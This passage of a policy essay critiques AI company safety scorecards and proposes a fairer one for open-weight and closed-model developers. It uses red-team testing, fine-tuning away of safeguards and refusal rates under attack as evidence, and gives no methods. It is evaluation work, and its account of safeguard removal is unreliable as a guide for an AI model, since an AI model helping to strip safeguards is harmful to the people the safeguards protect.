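Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks are an incomplete guide to behaviour. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. The ratings also leave out companies that have no framework, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. As a result, Cohere has a published score of 8% for a weak framework, while Mistral, which broke its promise to write a framework, has no score. The AI Safety Index, which uses SaferAI's indicators in its domain on frameworks, handles this better by giving Mistral an F.

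### A scorecard fair to both kinds of company

A fair scorecard would use the same questions for open and closed companies but allow different evidence for each kind. AI Lab Watch's identity checks showed that using the same checklist for both isn't enough.

| Question | Evidence from a company with a closed model | Evidence from a company with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm could a determined person do with the model? | Tests by people trying to get past its safeguards | Tests of a copy with its safeguards trained away |
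| Can the company keep a dangerous model from spreading? | Outside audits of its security against theft | The same audits, for models it hasn't published |
| What can it do about misuse after release? | Records of banned accounts and repaired safeguards | Early access for defenders, warnings to users and changes to later models |
| Can independent researchers check its claims? | Access to the model's internals, with freedom to publish | Published weights, with information about the training data |

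The question about harm should replace the fine-tuning indicator. The indicator records whether users can remove the safeguards, which they nearly always can when the weights are open, but the danger depends on what the model can do without them. A company whose altered model can do little harm shouldn't lose as many points as one whose altered model can break into a corporate network. This difference matters because the index isn't limited to companies with the most capable models. The institute kept DeepSeek in it even though DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the companies were chosen.

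Benchmarks need a similar correction in the other direction, because they can make an open model look safer than it is. Z.ai scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, but users can change its model. Suppose an open model refuses 94% of harmful requests as published and 5% after an hour of fine-tuning, while a closed one refuses 86% normally and 70% when skilled people attack it. The open model scores higher on the ordinary benchmark but refuses far fewer harmful requests under attack. A scorecard should report both results, along with how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

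Benefits such as privacy and research access belong in a separate column. They are good reasons to publish a model, but a company shouldn't be able to make up for skipping safety tests by letting hospitals run the model privately. The equal-weight calculation above allows this kind of trade, because credit for privacy and access cancels out the whole penalty for removable safeguards. With a separate column, readers who value openness could decide how much weight to give these benefits.

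Scorecards should also give missing evidence its own mark. An F for Mistral's framework is reasonable because anyone can see that there isn't one. An F for how a company treats whistleblowers is harder to justify when nobody knows how it treats them. The experts disagreed about this. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported. A scorecard could record "unknown" and still deduct points for secrecy, so that companies don't gain by staying silent.

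Readers should be able to change how much each indicator counts toward a company's score. When a user suggested this for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman offered to make a spreadsheet the same day. The Future of Life Institute could do it only if its experts graded each indicator, which would give them more work and less freedom. Someone who believes that open weights protect the public could then remove the fine-tuning indicator and see whether Mistral moved up, though on the figures above it probably wouldn't.

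A company's willingness to withhold a model is the hardest thing to score, because most companies have only made promises about it. Meta's older framework barred it from releasing a model that reached the framework's "high" level of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version replaced this rule with an instruction to deploy the model with mitigations. This is a large change for an open-weight model, since users can remove many of those mitigations. A fair scorecard would deduct points for the change whether or not Meta had published its latest flagship. It would give the highest marks only to a company that had withheld a model after a bad test result and let outsiders see the result.
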